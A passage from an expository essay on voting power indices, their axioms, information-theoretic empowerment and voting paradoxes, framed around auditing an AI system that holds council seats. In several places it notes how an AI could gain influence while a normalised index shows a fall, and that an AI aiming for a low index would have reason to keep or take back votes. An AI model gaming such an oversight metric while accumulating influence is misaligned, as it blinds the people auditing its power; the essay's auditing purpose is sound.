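Members' influence doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, as shares of a prize do. In Napel's council, the three Penrose-Banzhaf measures add up to 1.5. If two members vote yes and the third votes no, either yes voter could have defeated the proposal by voting no. Both were therefore pivotal, and adding their measures counts that vote twice.

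Felsenthal and Machover make the same point by putting a price on influence. Suppose you will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and you know nothing except the voting rule. The right to cast a member's vote is then worth the member's Penrose-Banzhaf measure times £1 million. On the nine-seat council, one seat is worth £273,000 and a second adds another £273,000, but the third adds only £234,000, the fourth £156,000 and the fifth £63,000. Each new seat adds exactly the influence its holder had just before the purchase, which shrinks as the bloc grows.

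A bloc's measured influence can also be greater than the sum of its members'. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, discuss a bloc of four Mediterranean governments in the European Union's then fifteen-member Council of Ministers. The four governments' separate measures add up to 0.325, but the bloc's would have been 0.355.

Two critics of the indices, Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, asked why these governments would form a bloc when their combined normalised index would drop from about 0.32 to 0.25. Felsenthal and Machover reply that a government wants influence over outcomes and has no reason to mind if other members gain some too. An auditor who tracked only an AI's normalised index could make the same mistake and report a fall in power while the AI's influence was rising.

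Napel recommends the Shapley-Shubik index for more than dividing prizes. It also applies, on this view, when members shape a proposal themselves along some scale, such as how much to spend. For a yes-or-no vote on a fixed proposal from an outsider, Napel recommends the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. Suppose that members who are shaping a proposal join a coalition in order of enthusiasm. The last one needed for a majority is the least keen of those who have to agree, and so can extract the most concessions. If every ordering is equally likely, the Shapley-Shubik index is the chance of being that member. Felsenthal and Machover think this kind of reasoning about orderings is too unrealistic to justify the index. On Napel's advice, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure would suit an AI that votes on fixed proposals from others, and the Shapley-Shubik index would suit one that negotiates the size of a budget.

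For committees that mainly divide up money, Napel prefers a third tool, the *nucleolus*. It is the division of a fixed sum that keeps the largest complaint of any coalition as small as possible.

### What the axioms assume

Mathematicians also defend an index by listing conditions, or axioms, that only that index meets. Three of them apply to both main indices.

*Anonymity* says that power depends on a member's role under the rule and not on the member's name. The *null player* condition says that a member who is never pivotal has zero power. The third, *transfer*, takes two rules v and w for the same members. Let v ∧ w be the rule under which a coalition wins if it wins under both, and v ∨ w the rule under which it wins if it wins under either. Then each member's power must satisfy

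power(v) + power(w) = power(v ∧ w) + power(v ∨ w).

Transfer means that when a change in the rule lets more coalitions win, its effect on each member's power depends only on which coalitions it adds (Haimanko 2025, *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*). For example, if one coalition becomes winning, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure rises by 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for each member of that coalition and falls by the same amount for everyone else.

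The two indices differ in what everyone's power adds up to. Pradeep Dubey proved in 1975 that adding the condition that everyone's power sums to one leaves only the Shapley-Shubik index. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) shows that if the sum must instead equal the total number of pivotal positions divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, only the Penrose-Banzhaf measure is left.

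| Index | Anonymity | Null player | Transfer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose-Banzhaf measure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pivotal positions / 2ⁿ⁻¹ |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Anonymity and the null player condition are hard to dispute as claims about the power that a voting rule confers. They don't hold for power in general, because the town's agent could sway the council through its briefing papers even without a vote.

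The transfer axiom is easier to doubt because it implies that a new way of winning is worth as much to a member who already has dozens as to one who has none. Felsenthal and Machover call it "by no means compelling" for a measure of voting power. *Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2001) restates the axiom more clearly and offers a weaker substitute. In that paper's version, too, a single axiom separates the two indices.

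The fixed total of one is the most contestable condition, because it already treats power as a share of a prize. Shapley and Shubik claimed that any other way of assigning power would break either symmetry or additivity, but the proof they relied on is for cooperative games in general. That proof adds games together, and the sum of two simple voting games isn't a simple voting game, because a coalition that wins in both would score 2 rather than 0 or 1. Napel admits that the total required for the Penrose-Banzhaf measure also looks artificial, because it more or less specifies the measure it is meant to justify. But Felsenthal and Machover argue that this measure doesn't need axioms to support it, since it is already the probability of something we care about.

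Haimanko derives the Shapley-Shubik index without assuming that the members' power adds up to a fixed total. The new axiom concerns a game in which nobody has a veto and one member, picked at random, drops out. It requires your power in the full game to equal your average power in the games that could result, but it has to hold for only one suitable game on each set of members. In Napel's council, your power is 0 if you leave and 1/2 if either of the others does, because the remaining pair must then agree. The average is 1/3, which is your Shapley-Shubik index, whereas your Penrose-Banzhaf measure is 1/2.

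The result depends on including the case in which you leave. If you average only over the departures of the other two, you get 1/2. In this council, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure then passes the test and the Shapley-Shubik index fails it. It isn't clear why the influence you have while present should depend on the chance that you will be absent.

### Penrose's square-root law

In 1946, with the new United Nations in mind, Penrose asked how much power each country's delegate should have in a world assembly if every person in the world is to have the same influence. The people of each country would vote yes or no on a proposal, and their delegate would then vote as the majority wished.

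In a country with an odd number m of voters, you decide the national result when the other m − 1 split evenly. If they all toss coins, this happens with probability

(m − 1)! / [((m − 1)/2)!² × 2ᵐ⁻¹] ≈ √(2 / πm).

A voter's chance of casting the deciding vote is about 1 in 1,250 in a country with a million voters and about 1 in 2,500 in one with four million, so quadrupling the population halves the chance. Your influence on the assembly is this chance multiplied by your delegate's Penrose-Banzhaf measure. For everyone to have equal influence, the delegates' measures must therefore be proportional to the square roots of the populations. The larger country's delegate should have twice the power of the smaller country's.

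The law specifies the delegates' power, but someone still has to find the votes and quota that produce it. The law also assumes that people vote independently. Napel describes a rival result for decisions along a scale, where people in the same country tend to think alike. In that case, equal influence requires each delegate's Shapley-Shubik index to be proportional to population itself.

Penrose also calculated the power of a bloc that always votes together when everyone else votes at random. Suppose 10,000 people each decide their vote by tossing a coin. The number of yes votes is within 50 of 5,000 about 68% of the time, so an AI operator with 100 accounts that all vote the same way decides the outcome about 68% of the time with 1% of the electorate. With 200 accounts, the figure is 95%. The Shapley-Shubik index of the 100 accounts is only 1%, because random orderings make every number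 of yes votes from zero to 10,000 equally likely, and few of those are close to a tie. Measuring how much power the accounts give the operator therefore requires first finding out how often the votes are close.

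## How are the two kinds of measure related?

In a yes-or-no vote, the two kinds of measure can give the same number. Suppose the AI system with three of the nine council seats votes last, after seeing how the six people voted. In 50 of the 64 possible voting patterns, the AI is pivotal, so its vote decides the outcome and its empowerment is 1 bit. In the other 14, its vote doesn't affect the outcome and its empowerment is 0. If each person votes by coin toss, the AI's average empowerment is 0.781 bits, the same number as its Penrose-Banzhaf measure.

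### Control and informativeness

In *Voting Power: An Information Theory Approach* (2010), the political scientist Abraham Diskin and the computer scientist Moshe Koppel work out the connection from the voting side. They distinguish two kinds of voting power. A voter's *control* is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once everyone else's votes are known. A voter's *informativeness* is the average amount by which uncertainty about the outcome falls when you learn only that voter's vote.

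Their starting point is a formula of Robert Dahl's, as Diskin and Koppel (2014) explain in a later chapter on measuring political power in general. If an outcome has probability p₁ after one action and p₂ after another, Dahl's formula puts the agent's power over it at |p₁ − p₂|. Diskin and Koppel object that this has no place for a third action, and that it treats a shift from 0.8 to 1 like a shift from 0.4 to 0.6. They measure the fall in uncertainty instead:

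Power = H(D | S) − H(D | S, X),

where D is the outcome, X is the agent's action and S is everything else that bears on the outcome. This is the mutual information between the action and the outcome for someone who already knows S.

In a vote, S is how the other members voted. All the votes together determine the outcome, so the second term is zero and the formula reduces to H(D | S), which is the voter's control. If the voter isn't pivotal, the others' votes already determine the outcome and no uncertainty remains. If the voter is pivotal, the voter's choice decides the outcome, so a voter who tosses a fair coin leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. When all patterns of the others' votes are equally likely, control is therefore the share of patterns in which the voter is pivotal. Diskin and Koppel point out that this share is the Penrose-Banzhaf measure.

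The two measures match when the voter is equally likely to vote yes or no. Heckel, Schober and Bossert (2011) proved a version for biased voters in *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks*, while studying how genes switch each other on and off. If all votes are independent, the probability that flipping one of them changes the outcome equals H(D | S) divided by the entropy of that vote. If the AI votes yes nine times in ten instead of half the time, its control falls from 0.781 to 0.37 bits, although it is pivotal just as often. Control is therefore a kind of effective empowerment, which depends on the voter's habits, while the Penrose-Banzhaf measure gives the potential empowerment of a voter who can see the other votes.

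### Voting blind

Members usually have to vote without knowing how everyone else will. The other votes then act as noise, so the path from a member's vote to the outcome is a noisy channel. We call the capacity of this channel the voter's *blind empowerment*.

Suppose you are one of three members voting by simple majority, and the other two vote by tossing fair coins. If you vote yes, the proposal passes unless both of them vote no, so it passes with probability 3/4. If you vote no, it passes with probability 1/4. The outcome is therefore the opposite of your vote a quarter of the time. The channel from your vote to the outcome has a capacity of 1 − h(1/4) = 0.189 bits, compared with 0.5 bits of control, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

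The gap between the two probabilities, here 3/4 − 1/4, always equals the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. A yes vote never hurts a proposal, so your vote changes the chance of passing only through the cases in which you are pivotal. When an odd number of votes rules out ties, the gap is centred on one half and blind empowerment is

1 − h((1 − PB) / 2).

| Voter | Chance of passing after a yes | Chance of passing after a no | Control, in bits | Blind empowerment, in bits |
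|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three, majority | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.189 |
| One of five, majority | 0.688 | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.104 |
| One of seven, majority | 0.656 | 0.344 | 0.313 | 0.072 |
| AI with three of nine seats, majority | 0.891 | 0.109 | 0.781 | 0.502 |
| One of three, unanimity | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.145 |

The AI with three of nine seats has the same capacity as a pump switch that does the opposite 11% of the time.

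A voter's empowerment rises as they see more of the other votes before voting. In the majority of three, suppose you see one colleague vote yes before you vote. Your yes then guarantees that the proposal passes, while your no leaves the result to the third member, who votes by coin flip. The capacity of the channel from your vote to the result is 0.322 bits, and by symmetry it is the same if the colleague votes no. Your empowerment is therefore 0.189 bits if you see no votes, 0.322 if you see one and 0.5 if you see both. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is 0.5 in all three cases.

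The right figure for an auditor to use depends on what the AI system knows when it votes. An AI that drafts the briefing papers and reads the councillors' replies can probably guess most of their votes, so control is the better estimate of its power. Control is also the cautious choice, because when votes are independent, blind empowerment can't be higher than the average empowerment of a voter who sees everything.

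### Within one council, the rankings agree

If two members of the same council vote by the same rule, the one with the larger Penrose-Banzhaf measure (PB) also has the larger blind empowerment. To see why, let A be the chance that a proposal passes when everyone votes by coin toss. A is the same for every member. A member's yes vote raises the chance to A + PB/2, and a no vote lowers it to A − PB/2, where PB is that member's measure.

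Now suppose a faulty machine records the stronger member's vote the wrong way round with probability e. The gap between the two chances shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e and stays centred on A. If you set

e = (1 − PB(weaker) / PB(stronger)) / 2,

the stronger member with the faulty machine has exactly the same effect on the outcome as the weaker member with a working one. The *data processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, says that noise added on the way into a channel can't increase the information that gets through. The weaker member's blind empowerment therefore can't be larger, and because the noise here does lose information, it is strictly smaller.

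In the council whose members hold 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, with 51 needed to pass, a proposal passes with probability 0.75 if the largest member votes yes and 0.0625 if it votes no. For the member with 20 votes, the probabilities are 0.5625 and 0.25. The largest member would have those same probabilities as the 20-vote member if a machine misread its vote 3 times in 11.

Heckel and colleagues reach the same ranking in a different way. They show that mutual information rises with an input's influence for any rule in which the input pushes the output in only one direction. Without that condition, the ranking can fail badly. For example, if a stairwell light has a switch at each end, flipping either one always changes the light. Someone who can see the other switch therefore has 1 bit of control, but someone who can't see it, and thinks its two positions equally likely, has a blind empowerment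 of zero.

Under a voting rule, extra support never makes a proposal fail, so voting rules can't work like the stairwell light. Other systems that an AI agent acts on can work that way, such as the storm-hit valve with its reversing button.

### Across councils, they can disagree

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure and blind empowerment can rank voters in opposite orders. A member of a three-person council that requires unanimity has a Penrose-Banzhaf measure of 0.25 and blind empowerment of 0.145 bits. A member of a seven-person council that decides by majority has a higher Penrose-Banzhaf measure, 0.313, but lower blind empowerment, 0.072 bits.

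The unanimity figure comes from a *Z-channel*, a channel in which one of the two inputs always gives the same output. A no always defeats the proposal. A yes passes it with probability q, here 1/4, because both colleagues must also vote yes. If the member votes yes with probability x, the proposal passes with probability qx, and the mutual information between vote and outcome is

h(qx) − x h(q).

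The largest value this can take, over all choices of x, is

log₂(1 + q(1 − q)^((1 − q)/q)).

With q = 1/4 this is log₂(1 + 0.25 × 0.75³) = 0.145 bits, which the member attains by voting yes about 38% of the time. Voting by a fair coin toss gives slightly less, 0.138 bits, which is the member's informativeness. For the simple majorities in the table, a fair coin is the best mix, so informativeness and blind empowerment are equal.

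The ranking flips because the Penrose-Banzhaf measure depends only on the size of the gap, while mutual information also depends on where the gap lies. Mutual information is higher when the gap is near 0 or 1, because the outcome then reveals more about the member's vote. If a proposal passes under unanimity, you can be sure that the member voted yes, but if it passes by a majority of seven, you learn little about how any one member voted. A gap of 0.25 centred on one half gives only 0.046 bits, less than a third of what a gap from 0 to 0.25 gives.

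*Canalizing Boolean Functions Maximize the Mutual Information* (2012) studies rules that are *canalizing* in an input, meaning that one value of that input fixes the output, as a veto does. Among rules that give a voter the same Penrose-Banzhaf measure, the voter's blind empowerment is highest when one of the voter's two choices fixes the outcome.

The complaint about Dahl's formula also applies to control. In a vote by coin tosses, control and Dahl's difference |p₁ − p₂| both equal the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. Control is therefore 0.2 bits both for a shift from 0.8 to 1 and for a shift from 0.4 to 0.6, just as Dahl's formula gives 0.2 for both. Blind empowerment is 0.114 bits for the first shift and 0.029 bits for the second. An auditor deciding which of an AI system's two council seats needs more scrutiny could reach different answers with different measures. I-power, the chance of changing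 what happens, is the more natural basis for that decision, but it would understate how reliably the AI can block things.

### Large groups and large blocs

The two measures also shrink at different rates as a council grows. In a simple majority of n members, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure is about √(2/πn), the approximation behind Penrose's square-root law. When the gap g is small, 1 − h((1 − g)/2) is close to g² / (2 ln 2). Putting the first expression into the second gives a blind empowerment of about

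1 / (πn ln 2) ≈ 0.46 / n bits.

Making the council four times as large therefore halves each member's control but cuts each member's blind empowerment to a quarter.

| Members | Control, in bits | Blind empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 101 | 0.080 | 0.0046 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.00080 | 0.00000046 |

Similar limits apply to any voting rule that treats all members alike. Makkeh, Theis and Vicente (2020), in *Partial Information Decomposition of Boolean Functions*, cite a theorem that no member's influence under such a rule can exceed 1/√n, where n is the number of members. Heckel and colleagues note that if members vote independently, their informativeness can't add up to more than 1 bit, since a yes-or-no outcome contains at most 1 bit. Each of n identical members can therefore have at most 1/n bits.

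Control has no such limit. In a majority vote of three, the members' control adds up to 1.5 bits, while their informativeness adds up to 0.57. Makkeh and colleagues use a scheme that helps to explain the difference. For two inputs, it splits the information about the output into parts that are unique to one input, redundant (available from either) or synergistic (available only from both together). A voter's informativeness is its unique part plus the redundant part, and its control is its unique part plus the synergistic part. Adding up the two voters' control therefore counts the synergistic part twice.

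Because blind empowerment grows roughly with the square of the gap, it also rises faster than control when an AI system adds its first few seats. On the nine-seat council, going from one seat to two doubles the AI's control, from 0.273 to 0.547 bits, but quadruples its blind empowerment, from 0.055 to 0.228 bits. An auditor who scored two copies of the same model separately and added the results would get 0.109 bits, less than half the pair's actual blind empowerment.

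### Where the match ends

The Shapley-Shubik index corresponds less closely to empowerment. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), a study of voting in Germany's Pirate Party, follows Philip Straffin's 1977 interpretation, in which a power index predicts the probability that a voter can decide the outcome. The Shapley-Shubik index gives this probability if each proposal has its own popularity p, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and each voter votes yes with probability p. Under these assumptions, the index is the average empowerment of a voter who sees the other votes.

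The Shapley-Shubik index no longer equals control, because the other members' votes help to predict a member's own. Under a unanimity rule for three, each member's index is 1/3, since the other two both vote yes a third of the time. When they do, the proposal is probably popular, and the last member votes yes with probability 3/4. That leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the last vote instead of 1, so control is a third of 0.81, or 0.27 bits. The index can also be read as a share of a prize, but that reading has no counterpart in information theory.

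*The Prediction value* (Koster, Kurz and colleagues, 2013) defines a member's *prediction value* as the chance that a proposal passes if that member votes yes, minus the chance that it passes if the member votes no. If each member independently votes yes or no with equal probability, this equals the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. But the paper shows that with three or more members, no probability distribution over coalitions makes it equal the Shapley-Shubik index in every game.

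The reason is how the indices weight coalitions of different sizes. Koster and colleagues show that an index of this family can match the prediction value only if the weight changes by the same factor with each extra member. For three members, the Penrose-Banzhaf weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so the factor is always 1. The Shapley-Shubik weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the factor is first 1/2 and then 2. When votes are correlated, the prediction value and informativeness both measure how well a vote predicts the outcome, which can differ from how much it influences the outcome.

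The standard voting power indices apply only to decisions with two possible outcomes, while empowerment also applies to decisions with more. In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2025) measure an agent's influence by its *menu*, the set of outcomes it can bring about given what the others report. In a yes-or-no vote, a pivotal voter has a menu of two outcomes and any other voter has a menu of one, so a voter's average menu size is 1 plus the probability of being pivotal. Since the rules are deterministic, the agent's empowerment given the others' reports is the base-2 logarithm of its menu size.

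Suppose the AI and two councillors each name one of five budget levels, and the council adopts the middle figure. If the councillors name levels 2 and 4, the AI can obtain 2, 3 or 4, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits (log₂ 3). If the councillors name the same level, the AI has no influence. When each councillor picks a level at random, the AI can obtain 2.6 different levels on average, and its average empowerment is 1.21 bits.

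Basteck and Lojkine restrict their framework to rules under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. They also distinguish freedom, an agent's influence over outcomes that matter to itself, from power over others, its influence over outcomes that matter to others. Measuring influence in bits doesn't separate the two unless someone first decides which outcomes to count.

*Mapping Power Relations* (2025) generalises differently, by measuring how much one player can help or harm another. In a yes-or-no vote, a player's score for power over itself is 1 if the player is pivotal and 0 if not. Averaging that score over the other players' possible preferences gives a voting power index.

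The other gap between the two kinds of measure concerns time. A standard index describes a single vote, whatever the vote is about. If the nine-seat council votes on whether to buy a park bench and then on whether to give the AI a fourth seat, the AI's Penrose-Banzhaf measure is 0.781 both times. But if the second motion passes, the measure rises to 0.938 for every later vote. Empowerment can reflect that difference if the horizon is long enough and the description of the state includes the later decisions.

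## When do voting power indices give paradoxical or wrong answers?

When a council adds members, reassigns votes or changes its threshold, a voting power index should show who gains influence. Sometimes the result is surprising because the voting rule itself has an unexpected effect. In other cases, the index is misleading because someone has rescaled it, or because real members don't vote as if by independent coin flips.

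### New members

Luxembourg's single vote was powerless under the Council of Ministers' 1958 voting rule because the quota was 12 and the other five states' votes, all even numbers, could never total exactly 11. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that this applied only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission. Without one, at least four states also had to agree, and the paper identifies the three large states as one coalition that then needed Luxembourg.

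Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, and the Community gave its members new weights. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell, but its power rose above zero. Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, called this the paradox of new members and found that it had also happened when new states joined the US Electoral College. It happened again in 1981, when Greece joined and no existing member's votes changed. Felsenthal and Machover calculated the power of each state after each enlargement:

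| From | Luxembourg's votes | Luxembourg's Penrose-Banzhaf measure | Luxembourg's normalised index | Ireland's Penrose-Banzhaf measure | Ireland's normalised index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 1 of 17 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1973 | 2 of 58 | 0.0195 | 0.016 | 0.0820 | 0.066 |
| 1981 | 2 of 63 | 0.0508 | 0.041 | 0.0508 | 0.041 |
| 1986 | 2 of 76 | 0.0195 | 0.018 | 0.0498 | 0.046 |
| 1995 | 2 of 87 | 0.0229 | 0.023 | 0.0363 | 0.036 |

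Luxembourg really did gain power when Greece joined. It had been pivotal in 5 of the 256 ways the other members could vote, and became pivotal in 26 of 512. From 1981 to 1985 it had exactly as much power as Ireland, though Ireland had three votes and Luxembourg had two. Felsenthal and Machover mostly blame these results on blunders in allocating the weights.

The same thing could happen to a council that tries to dilute an AI system's vote by adding people. Suppose an AI has one vote, as Luxembourg did, the other members have 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, and the quota is 12. The council then adds a person with one vote and keeps the same quota. The others' votes can now total 11, so the AI's vote can decide the outcome, and its Penrose-Banzhaf measure rises from 0 to 6/64, or about 0.094.

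Montero (2010), in *The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers*, found that the paradox also occurs in a standard model where members bargain in their own interest instead of voting by coin toss. In that model, a majority of members would have favoured the 1981 enlargement even if they had been dividing a fixed budget.

Ireland's chance of deciding a vote fell slightly when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, but its normalised index rose from 0.041 to 0.046 because most other members lost more. Felsenthal and Machover therefore warn against using the normalised index to compare power under different rules, even for the same member.

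That warning also applies to current forecasts. The Council now requires the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, calculate that admitting six Western Balkan states would increase the power of the smallest current members, but that every current member would lose power if Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia joined as well. Rounding may explain much of the difference. The 55% requirement means 15 of 27 states today, 19 of 33 with the Western Balkan states and 20 of 36 with all nine new members, so the share of states needed is highest when only the Western Balkan states join. But both indices the paper uses sum to one, so the small states' gain might be only relative, like Ireland's in 1986.

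Small differences in votes can affect power as much as new members can. If three members have 99, 100 and 101 votes and the quota is 150, any two can pass a proposal, so all three have equal power. If the quota is 201, a proposal passes only when both larger members support it, so the member with 99 votes has no power. Bachrach, Filmus and colleagues studied random weights that are nearly equal in *A Characterization of Voting Power for Discrete Weight Distributions*. They found that some quotas still give the strongest member about twice the Shapley-Shubik index of the weakest.

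### Quarrels and mergers

In the paradox of quarrelling members, two members seem to gain power by refusing to cooperate. Suppose Ann has two votes, Bob and Cat have one each, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. It passes only if Ann and at least one of the others agree. The normalised Banzhaf index is 3/5 for Ann and 1/5 each for Bob and Cat.

Now suppose Bob and Cat quarrel and refuse to join the same winning coalition. One way to model this is to delete the coalition of all three, which leaves two winning coalitions, Ann with Bob and Ann with Cat. Ann is pivotal in both, and Bob and Cat are pivotal in one each, so the index becomes 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Bob's and Cat's Shapley-Shubik values also rise, from 1/6 to 1/4, if you delete the orderings in which both of them come before Ann.

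But Bob and Cat gain nothing from their quarrel. If they always vote on opposite sides, exactly one of them votes yes, so Ann decides every proposal. Her chance of being pivotal rises from 3/4 to 1, while Bob's stays at 1/4, and he could use that influence only by voting the same way as Cat, which would end the quarrel. The apparent gain comes from deleting coalitions and then rescaling what is left. If an owner gave two AI agents opposite instructions and put them in Bob's and Cat's seats, Ann would decide every proposal.

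Mergers produce the paradox of size, in which a bloc has less power than the sum of its members' separate measures. Under the 1958 rule, the measures of France, Germany and Belgium sum to 0.8125, but a bloc of all three would have had 0.75. Felsenthal and Machover don't regard this as a defect, because adding the separate measures counts some votes more than once, and any reasonable measure will show the same effect.

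It is a more serious problem if a member takes over someone else's vote and appears to lose power. Suppose an AI has 6 votes, one person has 5, and five people have 1 each. A proposal needs 11 votes to pass. One of the five single-vote members then gives the AI a permanent proxy.

| | AI with 6 votes | AI with 7 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose-Banzhaf measure | 33/64 = 0.516 | 17/32 = 0.531 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 33/69 = 0.478 | 17/36 = 0.472 |
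| Shapley-Shubik index | 0.524 | 0.533 |

The AI can still do everything it could do before, and it now controls another vote. Only its normalised index falls. Felsenthal and Machover (2002), in *The whole and the sum of its parts*, distinguish blocs formed by annexation, as here, from blocs that members form voluntarily. The distinction matters when the index is read as a share of a prize, because members who expect a smaller joint share have no reason to merge, while an annexed member has no choice.

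### Giving votes away

A member's normalised index can also rise when they give votes away. Suppose an AI has 5 votes, a person called Dana has 3, three other people have 1 each, and a proposal needs 8 votes to pass. This weighted game is written [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1]. If the AI gives one vote to Dana, the game becomes [8; 4, 4, 1, 1, 1].

Before the gift, the AI could pass a proposal with either Dana or all three small members. It was pivotal in 9 of the 16 ways the other members could vote. Dana voted yes in eight of those, and in the ninth she voted no and the small members all voted yes. After the gift, the AI and the small members have only seven votes between them, too few to pass a proposal without Dana, so the AI is no longer pivotal in the ninth case. Every proposal now needs both the AI and Dana, and the small members have no power.

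| | Penrose-Banzhaf, before → after | Normalised Banzhaf, before → after | Shapley-Shubik, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9/16 → 1/2 | 9/19 → 1/2 | 0.55 → 0.50 |
| Dana | 7/16 → 1/2 | 7/19 → 1/2 | 0.30 → 0.50 |
| Each small member | 1/16 → 0 | 1/19 → 0 | 0.05 → 0 |

The AI's pivotal positions fell from nine to eight, while the council's total fell from nineteen to sixteen. The AI's share therefore rose from 47.4% to 50%, even though its influence fell. An AI aiming for a low normalised index would have a reason to keep the extra vote, or to take it back.

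Under the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, a member can't gain power by giving votes to another member. Suppose the giver has a votes, the receiver has b, and the giver transfers d votes. Let q be the quota and Y the number of yes votes from everyone else. If the receiver votes no, the giver is pivotal when q − a ≤ Y < q, and the gift raises the lower limit to q − a + d. If the receiver votes yes, the giver is pivotal when q − a − b ≤ Y < q − b. The gift lowers this upper limit to q − b − d but leaves the lower limit unchanged, because the two members still have a + b votes between them. In both cases, the gift can remove pivotal positions but can't add any. The same argument covers the Shapley-Shubik index, which gives each of these coalitions a fixed weight as long as the number of members stays the same.

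Felsenthal and Machover (1995), in *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power*, called three paradoxes "crippling": a member with more votes has less power than one with fewer, a member loses power by absorbing another, or a member gains power by giving votes away. Holler's count of minimal winning coalitions has the first of these defects. Felsenthal and Machover considered most of the other paradoxes paradoxical only in a weak sense, if at all. The paradoxes of new members and of size follow from how votes add up. The problems with proxies and donations come from dividing by a total that changes when the rule changes.

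Not everyone accepts that a measure of power must avoid these results. In *Postulates and paradoxes of voting power in a noncooperative setting*, Montero (2014) examined the payoffs that members get in a well-known bargaining model and found that they violate several of the conditions Felsenthal and Machover call essential. For example, a member whose vote never matters can still affect what the others get. But these payoffs are shares of a prize, and Felsenthal and Machover point out that a condition that suits shares of a prize may not suit influence, or vice versa. It is hard to see how a member could lose influence over an outcome by controlling an extra vote.

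### When votes aren't coin tosses

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure avoids the errors that come from rescaling, but it still treats every pattern of votes as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin. In *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) argued that power indices depend on a statistical model of voting, even though they may look like pure definitions. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the coin-toss model on real elections in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*.

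If everyone tossed a coin to decide their vote, the winning margin, as a share of the vote, would shrink in proportion to n to the power −0.5, where n is the number of voters. In state results for US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting power was −0.16. Congressional elections, state legislative elections and European national elections also gave powers closer to 0 than to −0.5. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, but its vote share was not about six times less variable, as it would have been if everyone had tossed a coin.

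Gelman and colleagues also tested why the model fails. They took presidential votes by congressional district, removed each year's national swing and randomly reassigned the districts to states. In these shuffled elections the best-fitting exponent was −0.494, almost exactly what the coin-toss model predicts. Real elections differ because a recession, a scandal or a regional mood moves many voters in the same direction.

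The chance of casting a decisive vote is therefore closer to 1/n than to 1/√n, which undermines Penrose's square-root law. If quadrupling a country's population cuts each voter's chance of deciding the national result to about a quarter rather than half, fairness requires delegates' power to be roughly proportional to population. The AI operator with 100 accounts among 10,000 voters also has much less power than the coin-toss model implies. If the yes share typically varies by 3 percentage points around an even split, the accounts decide the outcome only about 13% of the time, compared with 68% if the other voters toss coins.

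Voting power indices can be just as misleading for small councils. In the nine-seat council, the AI with three seats has a Penrose-Banzhaf measure of 0.781. Suppose half of all proposals are popular, so that each of the six people votes yes with probability 0.9, and half are unpopular, so that each votes yes with probability 0.1. Each person still votes yes half the time overall, but the AI is pivotal in only 11% of votes. If the six people instead form two parties of three that always oppose each other, the AI is pivotal every time. An auditor who knew only how often each person votes yes couldn't tell these councils apart.

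In 2003 Max Albert criticised the voting power approach as "measurement without theory". *The voting power approach* (List 2003) quotes him as saying that the theory of power indices makes no predictions that evidence could refute, and that political scientists could safely ignore it. List agrees that the theory makes no such predictions, but describes it as a theory of measurement that can supplement other theories.

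Other defenders reply that a priori indices were only meant to describe voting rules, not behaviour. Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, notes that Shapley, Shubik, Banzhaf and Coleman all made this clear. Leech argues that it would be arbitrary to give France fewer votes because it tends to agree with Germany, or Britain more because it tends to act independently. Those habits can change, and they don't show how many votes a new member should get.

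Leech also gives examples that need no assumption about how countries vote. In one, eight countries shared a seat on the International Monetary Fund's executive board. Spain had 30,739 votes in the group, Venezuela 26,841 and Mexico 26,108, while five Central American countries had 9,301 between them. A simple majority required 46,495 votes. Any two of the large countries could reach that figure, but no large country could reach it with only the five small ones. The three large countries therefore had equal power and the other five had none.

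Albert also objected to giving every pattern of votes the same probability just because nobody knows which patterns are likelier. Felsenthal and Machover answer that this principle causes contradictions when there are infinitely many possibilities, but is safe for a finite list of distinct ones. They add that a priori power is the best available estimate of power in the distant future, when the members' preferences and the issues are unknown. It is also a benchmark for actual power, which lets an auditor see how much alliances and opinions add to the power a member gets from the voting rule.

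Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should ignore passing political patterns. For example, nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes because its elections are rarely close. But they say a general rule should at least fit the world on average, and that treating all voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model in which neighbours tend to agree also treats all voters equally, and it fits the data better. Their objection seems right about the square-root law, which depends on how the chance of a tie changes with the number of voters. It matters less for comparisons between seats on one council, and it doesn't affect findings that a member has no power or has a veto.

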